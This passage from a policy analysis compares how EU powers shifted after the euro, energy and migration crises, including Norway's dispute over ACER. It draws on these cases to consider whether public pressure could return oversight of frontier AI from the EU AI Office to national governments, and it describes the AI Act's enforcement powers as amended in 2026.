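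Migration also touches identity and territory much more directly than model testing does. Voters in 2015 were arguing about who should live in their country, and very few people feel as strongly about how a company documents a safety evaluation. The same amount of public attention should therefore put less pressure on national governments to take back control of AI.

The growth of Frontex is a less certain guide to the future of the AI Office. Governments let Frontex expand but denied it the power to command them, whereas the AI Office helps to enforce binding rules. However, the AI Office's orders would go to companies, and most member states have no frontier developer to protect. A government that does have one might object to an order against that company almost as strongly as Hungary objected to its refugee quota.

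## Bank supervision after the financial and euro crises

The EU's border and asylum agencies got more money after 2015 but no power to overrule governments. A few years earlier, in the euro crisis, governments had given a European expert body that kind of power over their largest banks, although voters were furious about bailouts and austerity. *Politicisation and economic governance design* (Franchino and Mariotto 2020) reports that researchers who studied media coverage in six countries found the debate on reforming the euro's economic rules to be the most visible on European integration since the early 1970s. If public attention reliably returned power to national governments, it should have done so during the euro crisis.

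### National supervisors and national rescues

Until 2011 each EU country supervised its own banks. A bank licensed in one member state could open branches in all the others, and its home supervisor remained mainly responsible for it. Countries that adopted the euro shared a central bank, but each still supervised its own banks and funded any rescues itself.

Governments first responded to the financial crisis along national lines. When the Belgian-Dutch bank Fortis got into trouble in September 2008, the Belgian, Dutch and Luxembourg governments agreed to rescue it together. Within about a week, the Dutch government had bought the Dutch parts for €16.8 billion, and the Belgian government was selling most of the rest to BNP Paribas of France. Supervisors also ring-fenced banks, keeping a bank's capital and cash inside their own country in case it failed. During the euro crisis, the German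 supervisor pressed HypoVereinsbank to limit the money it sent to its Italian parent, UniCredit. This protected German taxpayers, but a cross-border bank is weaker if it can't move cash to where it is needed.

National rescues also tied governments' finances to those of their banks, as Schimmelfennig (2017) describes in *European Integration (Theory) in Times of Crisis*. When a government borrowed to save its banks, investors doubted that it could repay. Its borrowing costs rose and its bonds fell in value, which weakened the banks that held them. A euro country had no currency of its own to devalue, and the euro's rules forbade the other members to bail it out.

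### How supervision moved to European bodies

In January 2011 the EU opened three European supervisory authorities: one for banks, one for insurers and pension funds, and one for securities markets. They mainly write detailed rules and check that national supervisors apply them consistently. National supervisors kept responsibility for daily supervision, and the banking authority depended on them for its data. In July 2011 the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed the banking authority's stress test, but by October it needed a rescue.

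Governments went much further in June 2012, when Spain was struggling to save its banks and paying close to 7 percent on ten-year loans. Euro-area leaders agreed that their common rescue fund could put money directly into banks once a single supervisor existed. Germany and other creditor countries did not want to pay for banks that someone else had supervised badly. The EU treaty already allowed governments to give the European Central Bank (ECB) supervisory tasks by unanimous vote, so they did not have to amend it.

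The ECB took over supervision of the largest banks in November 2014. It directly supervises more than a hundred, which hold over 80 percent of banking assets in the participating countries. National supervisors kept the smaller banks, including nearly all of Germany's savings banks, as the German government had wanted, but the ECB can take over supervision of any of them. In 2015 the Single Resolution Board began handling resolution, the restructuring or closing of a failing bank without an ordinary bankruptcy.

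| Body | What it can order a bank to do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| European supervisory authorities | Obey EU law, usually after a national supervisor has ignored an earlier decision | Emergency and dispute decisions may not impinge on a state's fiscal responsibilities |
| European Central Bank | Hold more capital, stop paying dividends, give up a risky business or replace managers | Supervises only the larger banks directly |
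| Single Resolution Board | Change its structure so that it could fail safely and, once it is failing, impose losses on owners and creditors or sell it | The Commission, and in some cases the Council, can object to a resolution plan |

The ECB and the Board used these powers in June 2017. The ECB judged that Spain's Banco Popular was failing, and overnight the Board wiped out its shareholders and sold it to Santander for one euro. Authority had passed from national experts to European ones, who were further from voters, and not back to elected politicians.

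### What governments kept

Governments kept control of most of the money. They set up the rescue fund, the European Stability Mechanism, through a treaty among themselves and gave it €80 billion in capital. Buti and Krobath (2019) explain in *Should the eurozone be less intergovernmental?* that the existing EU treaties and budget were too limited for the emergency, and that governments pledging national money wanted to answer for it at home. This arrangement is slow because decisions usually need consensus and often national procedures as well. When Greece needed a bridging loan in July 2015, it was quicker to amend an EU regulation and use an older fund.

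Banks pay into a separate fund for resolutions, and a second agreement among governments covers how those contributions are transferred and pooled. Governments later agreed that the European Stability Mechanism should lend to this fund if it ran short. Every member had to ratify the change, but Italy's parliament voted it down in December 2023. Creditor countries had obtained the common supervision they wanted. Direct support for banks in debtor countries was supposed to follow, as leaders had promised in 2012, but no bank ever received it.

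Deposit insurance also stayed national. Each country's scheme guarantees savings up to €100,000, so in a severe crisis the guarantee depends on whether that country's government can pay. The Commission proposed a common scheme in November 2015. In 2017 Schimmelfennig named the German government as its main opponent. Governments still had not agreed on the scheme ten years after the proposal.

States can also close some banks under national law. Two weeks after the sale of Banco Popular, the ECB declared two banks in Italy's Veneto region to be failing. The Board decided that a European resolution was not in the public interest, so the Italian government wound up the banks under Italian law, using about €4.8 billion in cash from taxpayers.

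In banking, governments handed over supervisory authority but kept control of the money, which is nearly the reverse of the division of powers in migration policy.

### UniCredit's bids

Buying a large stake in a euro-area bank requires the ECB's approval, but governments can interfere in other ways. In November 2024 UniCredit bid for Banco BPM, a smaller Italian rival. In April 2025 the Italian government used its "golden power", a law for protecting strategic companies, to set conditions on the bid, including that UniCredit leave Russia. UniCredit withdrew the bid that July, citing uncertainty. The Commission objected that the conditions might break EU law, but it did not open an infringement procedure until November, four months after the withdrawal.

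The German government, which still held shares in Commerzbank from a rescue during the financial crisis, tried to stop UniCredit from taking over the bank. When it sold some of those shares in September 2024, it did not expect the Italian bank to buy them, according to Euronext. Olaf Scholz, then chancellor, called UniCredit's move to build a larger stake "an unfriendly attack", but by December the stake had reached about 28 percent. After UniCredit made a full bid in March 2026, Scholz's successor, Friedrich Merz, rejected "hostile and aggressive" tactics, according to Bloomberg's *Merz Slams ‘Hostile’ Tactics as Commerzbank Rejects Takeover Bid* (2026). In June the government refused to sell its remaining stake of just over 12 percent into the €39 billion offer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Germany Rejects UniCredit’s Commerzbank Bid on Last Day* (2026).

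The ECB approved the takeover anyway in October, allowing UniCredit to raise its stake in Commerzbank above 30 percent with no upper limit, which weakened Berlin's bargaining position, as Colliander (2026) wrote in *Italiensk storbank får ta över tyska Commerzbank*. The government settled on 19 November, on terms reported in Kommersant's *UniCredit договорился с властями Германии о покупке Commerzbank* (2026). Commerzbank will remain a public company headquartered in Frankfurt, and several members of its supervisory board must be German citizens, but Berlin dropped its demand to appoint two members itself. UniCredit is due to take control in 2027, according to Euronews' *Unicredit cleared by ECB to take control of Commerzbank* (2026).

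National intervention therefore helped stop a merger between two Italian banks but only delayed and softened the German one. The outcomes probably differed because the governments had different legal tools, as Germany's was acting mostly as a minority shareholder. Hans-Peter Burghof, a banking expert at the University of Hohenheim, told reporters that "Italians defend their banking system, and we do not".

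### Plans to centralise market supervision

Supervision of stock exchanges and other market companies has stayed mostly national. The European Securities and Markets Authority directly supervises a few kinds of firm, such as credit rating agencies. In December 2025 the Commission proposed extending this direct supervision to the most important trading venues, clearing houses and securities depositories, and to all crypto-asset service providers. The proposal needed approval from the European Parliament and a qualified majority of governments.

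Luxembourg and Ireland, which have large fund industries, had long resisted central supervision. Few voters have heard of a securities depository, so resistance to giving Brussels more power does not depend on public attention.

### Why the euro crisis ended in delegation

The euro crisis and the crisis over Europe's internal borders both provoked intense public disputes, but only the euro crisis led to major new powers for European expert bodies. Börzel and Risse (2017), in *From the euro to the Schengen crises*, attribute this difference to what people were arguing about. Börzel (2023) restates the explanation in *European Integration and the War in Ukraine* as a difference between "order" and "borders".

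The dispute in the euro crisis was about what kind of community the EU should be and what its members owed one another. Northern politicians said that southern governments had lived beyond their means and could expect help only if they obeyed the rules. They were harsh, but they still treated Greeks and Spaniards as members of the community. Many Europeans think of themselves as European as well as German or Dutch, so governments could win enough support for conditional loans and pass the details to supranational bodies. The Schengen crisis was about who belonged to the community. Right-wing populist parties could mobilise people who identified only with their nation, and governments that had lost the vote on relocation quotas refused to carry out the quotas.

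Börzel and Risse also think that the first crisis made the second worse. Moving controversial decisions to expert bodies kept them out of politics for a while but, according to the journal's summary of the article, "ultimately led to more, not less politicization". If they are right, the ECB's new powers are not conclusive evidence against the renationalisation argument, because some of the reaction may come later and in a different policy area.

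Russia's war against Ukraine shows a limit of their explanation. Börzel finds that governments again treated the crisis as a question of order. By mid-2023 they had agreed unanimously on eleven packages of sanctions and almost €75 billion in support, but had given EU institutions no significant new powers. Arguments about order may therefore make voters more willing to help other countries without making governments more willing to delegate.

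Schimmelfennig puts more weight on the cost of failure. French and German banks had lent heavily to southern Europe, so the two governments would have had to rescue their own banks if they had refused to rescue the debtor countries. In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS estimated that leaving the euro would cost a weaker member 40 to 50 percent of its GDP in the first year, and a strong one like Germany 20 to 25 percent. Such estimates are very uncertain, but even a far smaller loss could have made a rescue look cheap. Bringing back border checks cost governments much less. The ECB could also act on a large scale by itself, for instance by buying government bonds, whereas the border and asylum agencies could not.

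These explanations are hard to choose between because the two crises differed in what was disputed, how much harm failure would have done and how strong the European institution was. Schimmelfennig's seems to better explain why governments delegated, while Börzel and Risse's helps explain why voters let them.

### What politicisation did to the rules

Franchino and Mariotto tested the effect of politicisation on the rules for national budgets, a subject close to bank supervision. They divided 17 legal acts from 1993 to 2013 into their main provisions and coded what each one did. A provision could tighten or loosen governments' obligations, let the Council decide without unanimity (which they call pooling), or delegate a decision to the Commission. It could also constrain either institution. They coded the provisions independently, then settled their differences.

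The reforms of 2011 to 2013 were much more politicised than those of 1997 and 2005. If governments respond to public attention by protecting national control, the later reforms should have loosened the rules and delegated less.

| Share of provisions that | After the 2005 reform | After the 2011–13 reforms |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate powers to the Commission | 6% | 14% |
| Let the Council decide without unanimity | 18% | 14% |
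| Give governments leeway | 5% | 7% |
| Constrain the Commission | 14% | 21% |
| Constrain the Council | 25% | 15% |

The total number of provisions more than tripled, so the percentages understate the growth in the Commission's powers. About three-quarters of the delegating provisions concerned enforcement. Franchino and Mariotto conclude that policymakers did not give in to public pressure by returning the policy to national control. They think the danger of a euro break-up and governments' record of breaking the budget rules better explain the reforms.

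The figures also bear on the rival prediction, that power stays or moves upward under closer political control. Constraints on the Commission became more common, but its powers grew faster, so the number of constraints per delegating provision fell from roughly 2.3 after 2005 to roughly 1.5 after the later reforms. By this crude measure, political control loosened relative to the Commission's powers.

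The coding gives every provision equal weight, so a power to set data guidelines counts as much as a power to find that a government has broken the rules. The Council also kept the main role in imposing sanctions. The summary *Politicization and EU economic governance* notes that rule-breaking and quarrels between governments had themselves caused the public dispute. The same events may therefore have produced both the attention and the delegation, so we can't tell what attention alone would have done.

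Van der Veer and Haverland (2018), in *The politics of (de-)politicization and venue choice*, reviewed 138 articles on EU financial regulation and economic governance from 1999 to 2016 and found little on that question. They describe a cycle in which governments delegate technical decisions, and expert bodies and industry groups keep them out of public view. A crisis then draws attention and makes it harder for industry to get its way, until the public loses interest. One of the studies they reviewed found that anger at banks had given consumer groups an opening, but that the financial industry regained its dominance once public attention faded.

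None of the 138 articles examined public opinion on financial regulation, despite the outrage at banks, and none systematically traced how public opinion or election results affected EU decisions. Voters were angry about bailouts and austerity, but they may never have cared whether the European Central Bank or Spanish authorities supervised a Spanish bank. Finance is therefore strong evidence that public attention to a problem need not return power to national governments, but much weaker evidence about what happens when voters object to the supervisor itself.

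### Global standards that states write into their own laws

No international body above the European level can give a bank orders. Central bank governors set up the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in 1974, after the failure of Herstatt, a German bank, caused losses abroad. Its members are central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions. They agree on standards, such as how much capital a bank should hold against its loans, and each jurisdiction then writes them into its own law. The G20 countries created the Financial Stability Board in 2009, and it appears to be the model for Canada's proposed Technology Stability Board. It looks for risks across the whole financial system, coordinates the bodies that write standards, publishes a list of the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide, and reviews what its members have done. Neither body can penalise a country that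 ignores it.

States often adopt the standards late or change them. The Basel Committee has sent teams to compare members' rules with the agreed text. In December 2014 it graded the EU's version "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades, partly because EU law excused banks from holding capital against one kind of risk on many of their derivatives. The United States got the second-highest grade, "largely compliant". In 2017 members agreed on a last set of reforms to start in 2022, and later moved the date to 2023, but the EU applied most of them in 2025 and Britain chose 2027.

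A global AI body on this model would be fairly safe from renationalisation because it would have no binding authority for states to take back. Its members would still benefit from shared definitions and from reviews that embarrass those who fall behind, but a state under pressure from its own AI developers could weaken a standard when writing it into national law.

### The conditions that favoured centralising

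Four conditions helped to move bank supervision upward in 2012, and frontier AI meets them only in part.

The closest parallel between banking and AI is that harm can spread across borders. A failing bank in Spain threatened German lenders, and a dangerous model can harm people in countries whose regulators never examined it. But a bank's foreign losses appear in its accounts, so governments could estimate in advance what a collapse would cost them, while they have no comparable estimate for an AI accident.

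Governments also had a credible institution available. The ECB had its own resources and a reputation with investors, and the treaty guaranteed its independence and already allowed it to supervise banks. The AI Office has legal powers but few of the ECB's other advantages. It would probably need more technical staff and some successful cases before governments trusted it in an emergency.

Creditor states wanted control over bank supervision because they expected to pay for other countries' bank failures. Germany's government had resisted many forms of financial risk sharing, but it accepted common supervision to protect its own money. No EU government has promised to pay for another country's AI failures, so none has this reason to insist on a common supervisor. A shared compensation fund or joint public investment in computing could give governments that reason.

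Finally, investors imposed a deadline, because Spain had to borrow on particular dates. Its interest rates also showed every day whether investors thought leaders had done enough. After the pressure eased, governments took up proposals for common deposit insurance and a larger backstop for failing banks, but these stalled. An AI accident could cause as much alarm, but governments would not face a date on which they would run out of money, so they could wait until the public lost interest.

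## Energy regulation before and after the 2022 price crisis

Nearly all voters pay for electricity, whereas few had a view on who should supervise banks. When electricity bills rose sharply in 2022, governments came under pressure in a field where EU law gives considerable power to independent regulators and European institutions. Governments ran much of the emergency response but took back few of those powers permanently. The most serious challenge to this arrangement came in Norway, where an obscure EU energy agency itself became a national political issue.

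### Who decides what

The EU treaties let each state choose its own energy sources, so France can build nuclear plants and Austria can do without them. EU law regulates electricity trade much more closely. Each state must have an independent regulator, which sets or approves network companies' charges and the terms on which producers and suppliers use the grid. The EU Agency for the Cooperation of Energy Regulators (ACER) coordinates the national regulators and settles some of their disputes.

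In *HR-2023-2030-P* (2023), the Supreme Court of Norway examined ACER's powers under the 2009 EU law that applied to Norway. ACER could decide a cross-border question only if the national regulators had failed to agree within six months or had jointly asked it to. Such questions include how to allocate capacity on a cable between two countries and how to share congestion income, the money grid operators earn when a full cable connects an area with low electricity prices to one with high prices. ACER could not set electricity prices, license power stations or order a country to build a cable. A 2019 law widened its powers within the EU, but most of its decisions still need the support of two-thirds of a board of national regulators.

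### The 2021 judgment against Germany

Politicians had reasons to interfere with energy regulators well before 2022. Rangoni and Thatcher report that household electricity prices in Europe rose by a third on average in the years after 2008, and that consumers often held governments responsible despite delegation to regulators. For about two decades, the Spanish government controlled network tariffs, which make up around 40 percent of the final price. It returned control to the regulator in 2019, four years after the European Commission opened an infringement procedure.

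The German government interfered less visibly. The regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, set network tariffs, but government ordinances largely prescribed how, as Chambers explains. The Commission took Germany to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in September 2021 that this arrangement broke EU law (Case C-718/18). The ruling required the regulator to be independent of the national legislature as well as the government, according to White & Case's *European Court of Justice on Independence of German Energy Regulator*.

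Germany had argued that such decisions need democratic control. The court answered that a parliament can still define a regulator's duties and choose its leaders, and that courts can review its decisions. But the law firm BBH, which advises energy companies that the regulator oversees, warned of a "super-agency" that would write its own law and then apply it, Clean Energy Wire reported. The regulator had not asked for the extra power. Rangoni and Thatcher found that it stayed neutral, and some of their interviewees suspected that it was colluding with the government.

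At the end of 2023, just after the worst of the price crisis, the German parliament changed the law to move authority from elected politicians to national experts. But Germany was carrying out a judgment from before the crisis, so the change is better evidence of the strength of EU law than of what politicians do under public pressure.

### National responses to the crisis

Gas on the main European exchange cost around €20 per megawatt-hour before the crisis and briefly passed €300 in August 2022, after Russia cut its deliveries. Gas plants often set the price of electricity, so electricity became expensive too. The average EU household paid about €28 for 100 kilowatt-hours in the second half of 2022, up from €23.50 a year earlier, even after government help. In the summer 2022 Eurobarometer survey, more than half of respondents named rising prices as one of the two most important issues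 facing their country. In autumn 2015, 36 percent had named immigration.

Governments reacted quickly. France limited the rise in regulated electricity tariffs to 4 percent in 2022 and 15 percent in 2023. Germany used subsidies to cap the price of most of each household's electricity at 40 cents per kilowatt-hour until December 2023. Together, EU governments set aside more than €500 billion to protect consumers and firms. Germany also nationalised Uniper, a gas importer close to collapse, and France bought out the remaining private shareholders of its power company EDF.

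Rangoni and Thatcher, whose study ends in 2020, describe these interventions as a sharp rise in de-delegation. That description seems right where ministers overrode a tariff that a regulator would otherwise have set. But much of the response was public spending, which regulators had never controlled.

### The Iberian exception

Spain and Portugal wanted to go beyond subsidies and limit the price of gas used in power stations. In a wholesale electricity market, the most expensive plant needed to meet demand sets the price for every producer, so costly gas also raises what buyers pay for wind and nuclear power. The two governments won agreement in principle at an EU summit in March 2022. They first proposed a cap of €30 per megawatt-hour, according to Table.Media's *Spain and Portugal* (2022). In April they agreed with the Commission on a cap that would start at €40 and average €50 over twelve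 months, as the energy data company Volue (2022) reported.

For each unit of gas that a power plant burned, the scheme paid it the difference between the market price and the cap, and the governments expected plants to lower their bids accordingly:

payment per MWh of electricity = (market price of gas − cap) ÷ 0.55

The divisor reflects the assumption that a plant turns 55 percent of the energy in gas into electricity. With gas at €130 and the cap at €40, the payment would be about €164. Lower bids from gas plants then brought down the price of all the electricity sold in that hour. The governments also hoped to slow inflation, since Spain's regulated retail tariff followed the wholesale price (Robinson, Arcos-Vargas and colleagues, *The Iberian Exception*, 2023).

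Simulations suggest that the payments cut wholesale prices in Spain and Portugal by about 35 percent. The saving on bills was smaller, because Iberian buyers paid a charge to fund the scheme.

French buyers got the cheaper power without paying the charge. Exports to France filled the cables across the Pyrenees, and Spanish consumers in effect subsidized French ones by about €0.6 billion, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University. Problems at French nuclear plants probably added to these exports. Exports to Morocco also rose steeply. Although the EU was asking every member state to save gas at the time, power stations in Spain and Portugal burned roughly a fifth to a quarter more gas than they would have without the scheme. This raised gas use for power in the EU as a whole by an estimated 1 to 3 percent.

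The Iberian exception was a national measure that needed European permission. The Commission allowed it partly because few cables connect the peninsula to the rest of Europe, which limited the damage to other countries. The side effects would have been much larger if Germany, in the middle of the European grid, had done the same. The measure stopped having any effect early in 2023, when gas became cheaper than the cap, and it expired at the end of that year.

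### What governments decided together

In the same months, energy ministers adopted several EU-wide emergency laws. They used Article 122 of the EU treaty, which lets the Council act by qualified majority and without the European Parliament during serious supply problems. Hungary voted against both the gas-saving law and the cap on gas prices, but both passed.

| Joint measure, 2022 | Main numbers | Whether governments used it |
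|---|---|---|
| Gas saving (August) | 15% below the five-year average from August to March | Yes, as a voluntary target, and consumption fell by about 18%. The Council never made it compulsory |
| Limit on power producers' revenue (October) | €180 per MWh for producers with low costs, such as wind and nuclear | Yes, until June 2023, though several governments set their own limits |
| Levy on fossil fuel companies (October) | At least 33% of profits more than 20% above the 2018–21 average | Yes, or an equivalent national tax |
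| Joint gas buying (December) | Companies had to pool requests equal to 15% of their country's storage target | Yes, but they did not have to buy |
| Cap on gas prices (December) | Above €180 per MWh, and €35 above the world price of liquefied gas, for three working days | No. The conditions never arose before it expired in January 2025 |

High prices and a mild winter caused much of the fall in gas use, so the target explains only part of it. The cap on gas prices was never triggered. It may still have had some effect on traders, but prices had already fallen a long way by the time it came into force in February 2023.

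More than anything in the banking or migration cases, these laws fit the prediction that power moves upward under closer political control. Ministers made the main choices and gave experts supporting tasks. ACER, for example, monitored gas prices and would have announced when the cap applied. But governments also had a practical reason to act jointly, because they were bidding against one another for the same gas. This shared market probably did more than public attention to make them act together, though public attention made them act fast.

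### What lasted

Most of the emergency measures had expired by early 2025, but several changes to ordinary EU law remained. A 2024 reform of the electricity market kept the pricing system that Spain had wanted to change and created a permanent procedure for crises. The Council can now declare an electricity price crisis if prices pass certain thresholds, including a wholesale price at least two and a half times the five-year average. Governments may then temporarily sell power to households and small firms below cost. As with the Schengen rules rewritten in the same year, EU legislators provided for something that governments had already done.

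Another 2024 law allowed ACER to investigate suspected market abuse that affects several countries, such as a trader withholding electricity to push up the price. ACER can inspect premises, demand documents and penalise companies that refuse to cooperate, but national authorities still decide whether to fine companies for the abuse itself. ACER had mainly settled disputes between regulators, and its new ability to deal directly with companies is probably the clearest gain by an expert body after the crisis.

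In January 2026 the Council adopted a law to end imports of Russian gas by late 2027, over the objections of Hungary and Slovakia. The law restricts a choice about energy supply that states had largely made for themselves. The EU also gained influence over electricity grids. In June 2026, ministers agreed to spend more congestion income on cables between countries, but Sweden won the right to keep much of its share (Ulvin, 2026, *EU-landene enige om ny nettpakke*). In December the Council and the Parliament agreed on a final version, under which the Commission will plan the EU's power and gas grids (Ulvin, 2026, *Enighet om stor nettutbygging i Europa*).

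### Norway's dispute over ACER

Norway is outside the EU but takes part in its single market through the European Economic Area (EEA) Agreement. ACER cannot give Norway orders directly. It drafts a decision, and the EFTA Surveillance Authority, which supervises the EEA states outside the EU, adopts it. Norway's independent regulator must then carry out the decision, usually by instructing the state grid company, Statnett. By October 2023 this had happened once, with a decision that assigned Norway's cables to other countries to regions in which grid companies jointly calculate how much power can flow.

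The arrangement was controversial from the beginning. The Storting, Norway's parliament, approved it in March 2018 by 73 votes to 23. The campaign group No to the EU sued, arguing that a transfer of power on this scale needed a three-quarters majority. All 17 Supreme Court judges who heard the case disagreed. They called the transfer "of limited significance" and found that any effect of ACER's powers on electricity prices would be marginal compared with that of the cables and the common market.

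The critics had a real grievance, but ACER was a poor target for it. Norway gets most of its electricity from hydropower and was used to low prices. Just before the crisis, two new cables, one to Germany and one to England, connected southern Norway more closely to expensive markets. EU law also prevents governments from restricting exports merely to hold down prices at home. Norwegians had therefore lost some control over what they paid for their own hydropower, but mainly because of the market rules and the decision to build the cables. ACER was easier to campaign against than trading rules, and the long fight over it in parliament and the courts had made its name familiar.

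In January 2025 the dispute broke up Norway's coalition government. The Centre Party, a rural party opposed to EU membership and the junior partner to Labour, refused to accept three EU directives on clean energy and energy efficiency, according to The Barents Observer's *Government collapse in Norway as anti-EU party leaves Støre's cabinet*. Trygve Slagsvold Vedum, who led the party and was also finance minister, wanted Norway to regain control over what its people paid for electricity. *Norwegian finance minister blames EU energy policy for government collapse* (Hodgson, 2025) quotes him complaining of "price contagion" through the two new cables.

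The three directives over which the Centre Party gave up its ministries contained nothing about ACER, as the energy minister, Terje Aasland, later pointed out. On the day the party left, the prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said that Labour would adopt those three but not the other five laws in the EU package, citing instability in the European power market (MNI's *Norway Won’t Adapt Entire EU Energy Package*). One of the five was the 2019 law that widened ACER's powers, so Labour declined to give the agency more authority over Norway, although it wanted to stay in it.

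Although the Centre Party left the government, its share of the vote fell from 13.5 percent in 2021 to 5.6 percent in September 2025. The Progress Party, which also criticises ACER but campaigns mostly on tax and immigration, doubled its share to about 24 percent. These results are weak evidence about ACER because voters had many other reasons for their choices, but they do not suggest that campaigning for national control of energy reliably won votes.

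In March 2026, Sveian and Vedum asked parliament to start the process of leaving ACER (*Representantforslag 212 S*, 2026). They warned that an EU proposal to take a share of congestion income could cost Norwegian customers 3 billion kroner a year. Shortly before the vote in June, Vedum said the electricity crisis had proved the earlier warnings right (Johnsen, *Vedum før ACER-avstemning*, 2026). The committee's report, *Innst. 408 S* (Stortinget, 2026), sets out the parties' positions.

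| Position on leaving ACER | Parties |
|---|---|
| Start the process of leaving | Centre, Socialist Left, Red |
| First study the consequences of leaving | Progress |
| Stay | Labour, Conservatives, Greens, Liberals |

The four parties that wanted to stay held 88 of the 169 seats, so the motion had little chance. Aasland opposed it partly on practical grounds. Norway's regulator takes part in ACER's work without a vote. If it stopped attending, Norway would lose influence but the rules would still bind it. Withdrawing from the rules as well would breach the EEA Agreement and put the rest of Norway's access to the single market at risk. The Progress Party's request for a study suggests that even a party that disliked ACER took the consequences of leaving seriously.

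*De banker gjennom EUs lover* (Vermes, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a majority that included the Progress Party also voted down a proposal to make it harder for parliament to adopt EU laws. Norway has resisted EU laws more effectively by delaying them. The number waiting for adoption under the EEA Agreement reached a record 677 in September 2026, many of them on climate and energy, according to Energi og Klima's *EUs tydelige beskjed*. The Commission official in charge of the agreement questioned whether the same slow model could work for the EU's health union, which Norway wants to join. Delay has so far preserved some national control over energy, but it may reduce Norway's influence in other fields.

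### Where the pattern breaks down

In energy, emergency control was mostly national and often temporary, while legal powers over cross-border markets stayed in place or grew. The joint measures of 2022 were the largest exception to national control, because ministers could outvote a government on gas saving and on taxing windfall profits. Some national measures were meant to last. France still owns all of EDF, and the 2024 reform lets governments return to selling power below cost in a future crisis, but only if the Council agrees.

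The second half of the pattern holds better in law than in practice. Grid companies were supposed to offer at least 70 percent of their cross-border capacity to traders by the end of 2025. Balkan Green Energy News, reporting ACER's findings, wrote that meeting the rule in 2024 would have cut evening peak prices in central and south-eastern Europe by up to €78 per megawatt-hour on average, and that the deadline was at risk. In October 2026, Energi og Klima reported in the headline of *For tre år siden ble EU-landene enige om nye energilover* that almost no member state had followed up energy laws agreed three years earlier. Neither failure returned legal authority to a national government, but both left European rules weaker than on paper.

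Governments could also use subsidies to lower energy bills within weeks, without taking powers from any other body. They would mostly lack this option after an AI accident, because a subsidy cannot make a dangerous model safe. Ministers who wanted to be seen to act on AI would have to restrict its use, which would bring them into conflict with common rules sooner than in energy.

ACER had few powers and could not set energy prices, but it was still blamed for them in Norway. If AI causes large job losses, voters may similarly blame the AI Office because of its name, although it has no power over employment.

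## Who enforces the EU's rules on frontier models

The AI Office has power over frontier developers, though not over employment, and EU legislators expanded that power in the summer of 2026. The new law entered into force on 27 July, days after the Hugging Face incident became public. The Commission could enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models from 2 August. If public attention returns authority over AI to national governments, the change should appear first in the EU, because no other supranational body can give frontier developers binding orders.

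### How the AI Act divides supervision

Under the Act, the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and national market surveillance authorities enforce the rules on most systems. A model is the trained software that can write text or computer code, and a system is the product that people use, such as a chatbot or a hiring tool. Under the Act's definition, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75*, any mention of the AI Office means the Commission.

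| What needs supervision | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | Commission |
| A chatbot that the model's developer offers under its own name | AI Office |
| An AI system inside a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office |
| A hiring tool that another company builds on the model | National authority |
| An employer's use of that hiring tool | National authority |
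| An AI medical device, even one from the model's own developer | National authority |

One fault can involve both national and EU authorities. If a hiring tool rejects women because of a flaw in its underlying model, a national authority could act against the company that sold the tool, but it would need the AI Office to deal with the model's developer. A government can therefore use its own authority to regulate many of the products built on a frontier model, but not the model itself.

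### The Commission's powers over models

Developers have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not punish a company that ignored them. Its powers now range from asking questions to taking a model off the market:

1. It can request documents and information from a developer.
2. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole, it can evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board.
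3. It can require the developer to comply with the Act, or to reduce a serious risk that the evaluation has revealed.
4. It can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. It can fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The percentage determines the maximum fine for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

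The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) then set out detailed procedures. During an evaluation, the Commission can ask for a model's source code and its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. It can ask for as much access as the developer gives its own employees, and make the developer switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators did. It may also appoint outside experts, after checking whether they have worked for a developer in the previous 12 months.

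The Commission does not have to go through all five steps if it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence of an infringement. It can then keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. These rules have been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The Commission can use these powers without any member state's agreement. It must consult governments through the AI Board before an evaluation, and a committee of national officials gave its opinion on the procedures, but none of them can veto an order to a company.

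### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. The European Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council approved it on 29 June.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote Article 75 of the Act. Previously, the AI Office could supervise a system if one company had developed both the system and its underlying model, but the Act did not make this power exclusive. The Office is now "exclusively competent" for systems built on a general-purpose model if the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both. It is also exclusively competent for systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine. In both cases, its authority covers the system's provider, but it covers organisations that merely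 use the system only if they belong to the provider's group.

Including whole corporate groups closes a loophole that would have let a developer put its chatbot into a subsidiary and argue that a different company now provided the system.

Article 75 leaves four kinds of system to national authorities, even if the model's own developer made them:

- systems related to products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices;
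- high-risk systems for critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply;
- systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide, in so far as they fall under Article 74(6) of the Act;
- high-risk systems for the administration of justice.

The exception for police and borders applies only to systems that these authorities "provide", which under the Act means that they developed a system, or had it developed, and put their own name on it. A police force that buys a finished product from a frontier developer is only a user, so the AI Office would supervise the developer and a national authority would supervise the police. The exception's scope is also uncertain because of the reference to Article 74(6), which is about financial services, while Article 74(8) covers police and border systems. A court may eventually have to decide what the exception covers.

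The new law also sets out the AI Office's powers over the systems it supervises. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. If national law requires a judge's permission, the judge can check whether the measures are arbitrary or excessive, but not whether the investigation is necessary. If a company obstructs an inspection, national authorities must help, using the police if needed. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of a company's average daily turnover until it complies.

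National authorities got procedural rights in return. The AI Office must notify them before it takes a system off their market but does not need their consent. An authority that suspects an infringement can ask the AI Office to act, and the office must say within four months whether it will and, if not, why. The authority cannot take over the case if the AI Office declines.

### Which governments wanted more national control

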